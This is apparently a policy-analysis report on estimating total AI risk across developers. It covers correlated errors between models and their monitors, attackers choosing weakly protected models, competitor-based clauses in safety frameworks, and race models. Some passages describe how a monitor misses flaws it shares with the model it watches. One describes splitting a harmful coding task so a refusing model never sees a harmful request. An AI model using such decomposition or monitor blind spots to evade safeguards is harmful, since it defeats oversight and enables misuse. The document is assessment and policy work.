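Developers often use one model to monitor or grade another, which works less well when the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of the code changes that a model writes contain a dangerous flaw, and a monitoring model misses 10% of flaws in general. If the two models' errors are independent, one change in 1,000 has a flaw that the monitor misses. But if the monitor misses 60% of the flaws that this model tends to introduce, six in 1,000 do.

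Studies of grading provide direct evidence of this. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour similar models, including those from other companies. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave a smaller Qwen model a score of 71% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

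Choosing a monitor from another developer helps, but less than it would if the models failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Different models failed together less often than copies of one model did, but taking a majority vote improved results by less than half as much as independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that developers train on overlapping public data and may build on the same base models, so it recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes.

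The same problem limits the use of AI models as experts on risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. N forecasters with equal error variance and an average correlation ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which is 1.2 for these three models. An assessor who asks all three for a probability and gets similar answers learns little more than they would from asking one.

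### Attackers choose the model

An accident can happen at any company, but someone planning an attack decides which model to use. An informed attacker picks the most useful model whose safeguards they can get past. For example:

| Model | Attack succeeds if the model helps | Attacker gets past the safeguards | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict safeguards | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| B, weaker safeguards | 40% | 5% | 2% |
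| C, open-weight | 30% | 100% | 30% |

An informed attacker chooses C and succeeds 30% of the time. Trying all three models would raise this only to about 32%, even if the attempts were independent. Halving the chance of getting past A's safeguards does nothing to stop this attacker. If A lost its safeguards completely, however, the attacker would switch to A and succeed 50% of the time. (Whether A may relax its safeguards because C has none is a separate question.)

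Some attackers use the model they already know. If they choose A, B and C in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%, their average success rate is 4.2%. If a fifth of all attackers are informed and the rest choose out of habit, the overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4.2%, or about 9.4%. This estimate depends heavily on the share of informed attackers, and the best evidence of that share is probably in police reports and developers' records of banned accounts.

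The table also leaves out attackers who use several models together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this kind of attack by dividing harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that is more likely to comply. The capable model received only requests that looked harmless, so nobody had to break its safeguards.

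In one experiment, models had to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw in 300 test cases. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded in 43% of cases. When Jones and colleagues had each model do both parts of the work, there was little or no improvement, so dividing the task does not explain the result by itself. The gain was smaller with some other models. Mixtral 8x7B, for instance, went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus.

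This early demonstration used models that are now far out of date, and another AI model graded the results. But success generally rose when either of the two models was stronger, which is concerning now that open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found a related danger, which is that further training on a protected model's answers makes an open-weight model more capable of harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduced a benchmark that compares how agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, respond to a whole harmful task with how they respond to its separate parts.

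Tests of one model at a time can therefore miss risk that exists only when attackers have access to two. An evaluator could pair each new closed model with the strongest open-weight model available and compare the pair's success rate with that of either model alone. The evaluator would need to repeat the test after each new open-weight release, even if the closed model had not changed. The developer of the closed model may have no warning of such a release, so an outside assessor would be better placed to run these tests regularly.

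### Users, time and defenders

The yearly risk from a model depends on how many tasks it runs as well as its failure rate per task. If a model causes a serious accident once in 10 million tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a year has a 9.5% chance of at least one accident that year. A company that runs 10 million tasks with the same model has a 63% chance. Total risk can therefore rise when customers move from a small developer to a large one with a less reliable model, even if neither model changes. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about the lowest success rates they report, since a deployed agent may read thousands of outside documents and messages a day.

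The total risk also depends on the period covered. A constant yearly risk of 4.9% becomes 22% over five years. The yearly risk won't stay constant when models and safeguards change every few months, so an assessor should estimate each year separately and give later years wider ranges.

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then adjust for how a developer releases the model. Public API access has a weight of 1, restricted access has a lower weight, and open weights may have a higher one. Suppose attackers would make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, succeed in 2% of them, and cause $1 million of damage each time. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises from $20 million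 to $60 million, so AI adds $40 million.

Adding up developers' separate estimates can count the same attack attempts several times. Suppose there will be 2,000 attempts in total. If five developers each assume that all of them will involve their own model, the sum of their estimates is 10,000. An assessor should estimate the number of attempts once for the whole field and then divide them among the models.

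Defenders use the same models as attackers, which can lower the success rate of attacks. If AI increases the number of attacks by half but helps defenders cut the success rate by a third, the number of successful attacks doesn't change. Shared mistakes between models may even help defenders, because a defender using a model similar to the attacker's is likely to find the same flaws. This only helps if the defender looks first and installs the fix in time.

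### Developers nobody has assessed

Four of the eight developers in the earlier table of capability scores (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI) did not appear in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Since companies could leave that exercise without an announcement, an assessor should not treat the four that remained as a random sample of the field. Companies' safety commitments don't make up for the missing information. Twenty companies had promised to publish safety policies by December 2025, but METR found that only twelve had done so.

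Outsiders may not even know which developers' models a government is testing. The US Commerce Department announced in May 2026 that it would test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

Leaving a developer out of the formula is the same as setting its risk to zero. Suppose four assessed developers have a 1% risk each and four others have not been assessed. If the assessor leaves out the unassessed developers, the total risk is 3.9%. If they are as safe as the assessed ones, the total is 7.7%. If their risk is 5% each, the total is 21.8%, and most of it comes from the developers the assessor knows least about.

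An unassessed company is not necessarily dangerous. Some have less capable models or use AI less in their own research, and a company may decline assessment for reasons unrelated to safety. An assessor can narrow the range of risk estimates by testing released models without the company's help, as METR has done with DeepSeek's, though this reveals little about internal use. Even for companies that take part, the estimates need wide margins of error. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were evaluating serious risks, but that the evaluations had weak validity and outside reviews were far from independent.

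Leaving out a developer distorts estimates of misuse more than estimates of accidents. Omitting one of eight similar companies from an accident estimate lowers the total by about an eighth. If the missing company is the one an informed attacker would choose, the estimate for that attacker can be wrong by any amount. In the example above, leaving out model C would lower the attacker's estimated chance of success from 30% to 2%. An assessor with limited time should therefore examine the most capable poorly protected model first, whether or not its developer cooperates.

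### Reporting a range

A total of "4.90%" looks much more precise than the guesses behind it. A small table of results under different assumptions is more honest. This one gives the yearly chance of at least one accident among five developers:

| Risk from each developer | All causes shared | Half of the risk shared | All causes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
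| 3% | 3% | 8.7% | 14.1% |

An assessor who considers all of these assumptions plausible could report a central estimate of about 3%, with a range from 0.3% to 14%. Better estimates for individual developers would narrow this range most, because in the table, uncertainty about each developer's risk changes the total by a factor of about ten, while uncertainty about shared causes changes it by up to five. Shared causes matter far more for the chance that all five developers fail at once.

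The report should list the developers it covers and give separate figures for accidents and misuse, because the two are estimated by different rules and a single figure would hide that. It should also state the assumptions behind the range for unassessed developers.

Expert surveys provide a rough check on a total built up company by company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five of them, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective protections. On those figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 78% if the risks were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they overlapped as much as possible. The experts' judgements agreed with those on forecasting platforms only to within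 a factor of ten, and the survey acknowledges that biases may have inflated them. A large disagreement between the survey and the company-by-company total is a reason to look for a missing developer or type of attack, but the survey is too imprecise to correct the total.

Sometimes an assessor should not give a number. Anterola and colleagues described their cyber figures as illustrative because they had to choose many of the inputs themselves. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a figure and listed the missing evidence instead. In such a case, the assessor should write "not estimated" and state that the total excludes that risk, since readers could mistake a blank for zero.

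## Deciding what a rival's weaker safeguards justify

Safeguards cost money and slow a company down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. A company may ask what its safeguards achieve when a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones. Strict safeguards may prevent little harm if attackers will use the rival's model instead, but relaxing them adds to the total risk if many attackers won't.

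### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines for marginal risk. They include a world without AI, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For the earlier-year baseline, the brief cites Alaga and Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), a workshop paper on distinguishing baselines.

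Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever a new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by more than five percentage points. With the new model, novices succeed 14% of the time.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Change with the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | +12 points | Add safeguards |
| Models available in 2023 | 4% | +10 points | Add safeguards |
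| The company's previous model | 11% | +3 points | No change |
| A rival's current model | 15% | −1 point | No change |

The new model's test result is the same in every row. Comparing it with a world without AI measures all the danger AI has added, while comparing it with a rival's model measures only what this release adds, and only if the rival's model stays available and attackers would use it. The company's previous model is the easiest baseline to test, but using it lets small increases in risk accumulate from one release to the next.

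One policy can use more than one baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons partly by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. But when deciding whether to proceed with a model, Anthropic may also argue that rivals' current models already pose much of the risk. A model could therefore cross the threshold under the first comparison and still go on sale because of the second.

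Few other industries reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. The closest parallel is biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

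### What the safety frameworks allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with a safety framework explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026), so the table gives a date for each.

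| Developer and version | How a rival's model can matter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic commits to the strictest measures only if rivals have strong ones or it has a clear lead | It must publish its comparison with rivals, and its board must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones | Total risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must announce the change and stay stricter than the rival |
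| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company may lower its security if publicly available models have weaker security | Its model's abilities must not differ meaningfully from theirs |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if an attack would not happen without it | Meta does not explain how it applies this test |

OpenAI put its clause under the heading "Marginal risk" in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause drew criticism that same month (Fortune, 2025). It also requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker and to share information showing that its own remain stricter. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *Path to Astra* shows that it still applied the framework in September, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability.

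In February 2025, Google DeepMind had a broader clause that made adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that clause in September and kept the narrower provision on security. Microsoft compares its models with available open-weight models and other tools. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools, which may include rivals' models.

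Read literally, Meta's test has an odd result when two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Neither model would be critical, because an attacker who lacked one could use the other.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, separates security measures from safety measures. Williams and colleagues think the code lets a company compare itself with open models when it sets its security, but they find it unclear whether a company may do the same for safety. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so the ambiguity is probably real. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because a thief who can download an equally capable model gains little by stealing one, while weaker safety measures can harm users who would never have used the open model.

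### Anthropic's plans for itself and for the industry

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to say it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the exception in a footnote but opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate measures. Many readers took that commitment to be binding.

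In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep at least its current protections on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters on inputs and outputs, access controls and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation to the industry.

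Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and careful developers will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

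Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned for strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows how good the rivals' safeguards are, a company would have kept the stronger safeguards under the old rule but keeps the weaker ones under the new rule.

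An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Third, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

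In a multipolar field, the first two situations may rarely occur. A close rival rules out the first, and one careless or secretive rival rules out the second. If four competitors matter and each independently has a 70% chance of providing strong evidence that its risk is contained, the chance that all four do so is 24%. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

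A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's central estimate in November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, comes close to the second definition. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet this definition but had not classified any current model as meeting it. If Anthropic meets the definition while OpenAI is close behind and other rivals reveal little, neither commitment to delay would apply.

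If Anthropic relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These are useful checks, but the company still makes both the comparison and the decision. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it.

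### Checking the rival's model and its safeguards

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker must establish that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are in fact weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies struggle to establish even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 while still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a rival's model would often have to rely on published scores, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with two harnesses, which shows how misleading such a comparison could be.

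Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and a model's behaviour may not reveal them all. Two companies may also use different techniques that protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to judge a rival's.

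OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) describes making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position could hardly meet OpenAI's own requirement to confirm rigorously that a closed rival's safeguards are weaker.

Mistakes in these first two steps are also likely to favour relaxing safeguards. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to believe that a rival's model is dangerous and badly protected, since that belief would let it save money. More rivals give it more chances to be wrong. If a company examines seven rivals and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that each one justifies weaker safeguards, the chance of at least one such mistake is 52%.

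Open-weight models are the exception, because a company can test one itself and confirm that no access controls remain. But even the best of them rarely match a closed model on the day of its release, so they give a company a better argument for relaxing the safeguards on an older model they have since caught up with.

For closed models, an outside assessor could carry out the first two steps. It could test both companies' models in the same harness, review both sets of safeguards confidentially, and publish only whether the conditions hold. If the rival refuses access, the company should treat the question as unanswered and keep its safeguards.

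### Whether the total risk would stay the same

Even if a rival's model is equally capable and less protected, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For misuse, Williams and colleagues name three: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

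Suppose three equally capable models give an attacker a 5%, 10% and 40% chance of useful help, because their safeguards differ. The companies have 60%, 30% and 10% of users. An informed attacker uses the third model and has a 40% chance whatever the first company does. An attacker who chooses a model simply by its popularity has an average chance of:

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 10%

Now the first company lowers its safeguards to the level of the third:

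0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 31%

The most dangerous model available is no more dangerous than before, but an uninformed attacker's chance of success has tripled. If a share w of attackers is informed, the average chance across all attackers rises by 21 × (1 − w) percentage points. With half of them informed, it rises from 25% to 35.5%. The increase stays below one point only if more than 95% of attackers are informed.

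OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would help only a little here. If the first company stopped at 35% instead of 40%, an attacker choosing by popularity would still have a 28% chance. How much the chance rises depends mostly on how many people use the model, which none of the clauses in the table mentions.

Switching costs can keep even an informed attacker on the more popular model. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some skill to run, while a closed one needs only an account. An attacker's existing software may also be built around one company's product. Williams and colleagues expect these costs to be low in most cases, but higher for someone moving from a closed model to an open one.

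The third condition fails if the models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. Without safeguards, model A completes the first step 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and model C's success rates are reversed. The two models are equally capable overall, since each would complete the whole attack 40% of the time. An attacker who can use both models succeeds 64% of the time by using the better one for each step. If A's safeguards had blocked its help with the first step, removing them raises an informed attacker's chance of success from 40% to 64%. The earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 wrote flawed code together shows that such gains can occur in practice.

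The argument for relaxing safeguards is stronger when the threat is theft by a well-funded state. Such a state probably knows which companies have equally good models and can attack the one with the weakest security. If one company has a 5% chance of losing its weights and another has a 50% chance, reducing the 5% to 1% does little to keep the capability from that state. This helps explain why Google DeepMind's clause concerns security and why Anthropic made its most expensive security measures conditional. But the argument holds only if the models are equally capable, since a state would otherwise have good reason to steal the better one.

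Accidents are different because users don't choose them. Suppose a model with strict safeguards seriously harms the mental health of one user in a million, and a rival's model with weak safeguards harms ten in a million. If the strict model has 100 million users and the weak one has 10 million, each harms 100 people. If the first company then adopts its rival's safeguards, its model will harm 1,000 people, and the 100 people the rival already harms don't justify the additional 900.

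The comparison is weakest for loss of control, because a second risky model adds its own chance of escape to the first one's. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. A company could therefore have a defensible case for relaxing its protection against theft but none for relaxing its protection against accidents or loss of control. It should have to argue separately for each kind of harm.

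### Small increases that add up

Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, with separate causes, so the total is about 1%. If one relaxes its safeguards and its chance rises to 0.4%, the total rises to about 1.2%, which that developer might reasonably call a small increase. If the other four then make the same decision for the same reason, the total reaches about 2%, double the original figure, although each decision added only about 0.2 percentage points.

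Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They distinguish it from a faster race to the bottom, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others follow to stay competitive. When companies use their rivals as the baseline, the least responsible one effectively sets the standard for all of them.

A rule that requires each company to stay stricter than the rival it cites as justification should prevent two companies that both obey it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If A is stricter than B, then B cannot use A as an excuse. But the rule works only if the companies judge each other correctly. Suppose A and B both start with a 1% risk, and each believes the other's risk is a quarter higher than it really is. They take turns loosening their safeguards until their own risk is 90% of what they believe the other's to be. Each move then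 sets the mover's risk at 1.125 times the other's actual risk. After ten moves, the latest mover's risk is 3.2%, and both companies can sincerely claim that they always stayed stricter than their rival.

A limit on total risk would address both problems. If a regulator capped the combined yearly risk from all five developers at 1%, a company could move from 0.2% to 0.4% only if the others together cut theirs by 0.2 percentage points. Estimates of total risk are too rough to enforce such a cap precisely, but a regulator could still require companies to notify it before relaxing a safeguard, and it could add up the expected increases across the industry. Any permission should also expire on a fixed date. Otherwise the rival may fix its safeguards while the company keeps its weaker ones, and other companies could then use that company as an excuse to weaken theirs.

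### Whether one company should hold back alone

Anthropic's argument against one company pausing alone is partly right. In the example with three models, suppose the first company withdraws its model and the attackers who chose it move to the other two in proportion to their popularity. The chance that an attacker who chooses by popularity gets useful help then rises from 10% to 17.5%. Withdrawing a well-protected model can therefore increase misuse. But lowering its safeguards to the weakest level would raise the chance to 31%, so the best option in this example is to keep both the model and its safeguards.

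The benefits a careful company claims for staying at the frontier also have to outweigh the risk it adds. Suppose four less careful rivals each have a 0.4% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 1.6% in total. If a fifth company continues with equally weak safeguards, it adds another 0.4%. Continuing then lowers the total only if the company's research and example reduce the rivals' combined risk by more than a quarter. If stronger safeguards limit its added risk to 0.2%, it breaks even with a reduction of an eighth. A company that justifies staying in the race this way therefore has reason to keep its safeguards strong, unless they are so burdensome that it would lose its influence.

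Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the influence he has in mind a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him explaining one way it works. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, and it gives little evidence of how much the rivals' practices improved.

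thezvi objects that Anthropic's rush towards more powerful AI encourages others to race as well. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so in his view this is a poor trade. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can lead by example from second place. If so, a careful company could accept a modest delay without giving up its influence.

Companies have held back on their own several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements slow down releases. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας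 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents.

Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, a six-week delay that sets back every later model by the same time would leave a company about 1.6 points behind where it would otherwise be, which is less than the uncertainty in a leading model's score. OpenAI was still second on Artificial Analysis' index in November, although the full effect of its pauses may not be visible yet. These cases show that a company can spend a few weeks improving its safeguards without handing control of the field to its least careful rival. They don't refute Anthropic's argument, because a year's pause would put a company 14 points behind and might well leave it unable to compete.

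Whether Anthropic was right to stop promising longer pauses is a harder question. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the decision but came to see it more positively. They describe three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind; keep the promise and then use its exception, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small; or drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, partly because the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

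They still think something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite the change to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return. And they argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has.

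*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a longer list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes the dropped commitments. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company something, including its delay of Mythos and its very strict filtering of biology questions. thezvi, who wrote the piece, accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The biology filters are the more relevant example because they show a company maintaining an expensive safeguard while it competes.

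Amodei has since made claims that fit poorly with a policy of waiting for rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the way each one builds it "matters enormously", because its safeguards help determine whether someone can misuse its model. If that is true, a rival's carelessness removes only part of the value of a company's own safeguards.

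Companies also have selfish reasons to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and leave a company better prepared for future regulation. Relaxing a safeguard also creates legal risk. A company that once protected against a danger cannot easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable, and pointing to an equally careless rival may not help it in court. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable.

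## Publishing results and checking agreements among rivals

A company can only compare its safeguards with a rival's if someone publishes evaluation results, and the rival will read them too. Suppose an assessor reports that company B is three weeks behind company A. B's managers may decide that shortening one safety test would put them in front, and A's managers may decide that they don't have time for a long one. If the assessor instead reports that B is a year behind, B might stop trying to catch up, or drop its precautions altogether. Publication can therefore change the risk the assessor has just measured, and researchers have built mathematical models of races to work out whether it raises or lowers that risk.

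### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

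A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

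With no information, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins would end in disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to about 49%, so the cut would leave it worse off.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. Weak teams take more risks because they would probably lose otherwise. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses s = 0.75 and, if it wins, has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is 33.3%.

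When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then gain about s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s by losing. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which is s = Δ/e. If e = 1 and the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If they are 1.5 and 0.3, the leader chooses total safety and the risk is zero. The average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities is 41.7%.

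Knowing the rival's capability therefore raises safety when the gap is wide and lowers it when the gap is narrow. On average it lowers safety in this example, by 8.3 percentage points. The average gap is half the leader's capability, which is the safety level the leader would have chosen without knowing the rival's capability. But safety can't exceed 1, so a lead of more than 1 adds no further safety, and this ceiling accounts for the whole difference.

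The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

In the third row, where the teams are less hostile, telling them each other's capabilities lowers the risk. This result follows from the paper's equations and is an exception to its often-cited conclusion that more information raises the danger. The last row suggests that the number of competitors can matter more than what they know, since going from two teams to five raises the risk by at least 25 points in every column.

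### When openness lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is:

chance that i wins = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. A state has little reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves its chances, even when it knows its rival is close.

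Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a close rival's public demonstration, and its launch pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not provoke a race.

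These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because they were chosen to show each combination of secrecy and distance. The missile case is still a good argument for independent evaluation. American officials acted on a false estimate, and a trustworthy count of Soviet missiles would have shown them that they were ahead. Companies that exaggerate what their unreleased models can do could cause the same mistake.

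The theory also predicts that a competitor who learns it is far behind will often stop racing. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind developed less safely. They played a race of at least five rounds without knowing when it would end. Behavior in an experimental game may not carry over to companies, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a developer will become more cautious when it learns it is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, the laggard's behavior also depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

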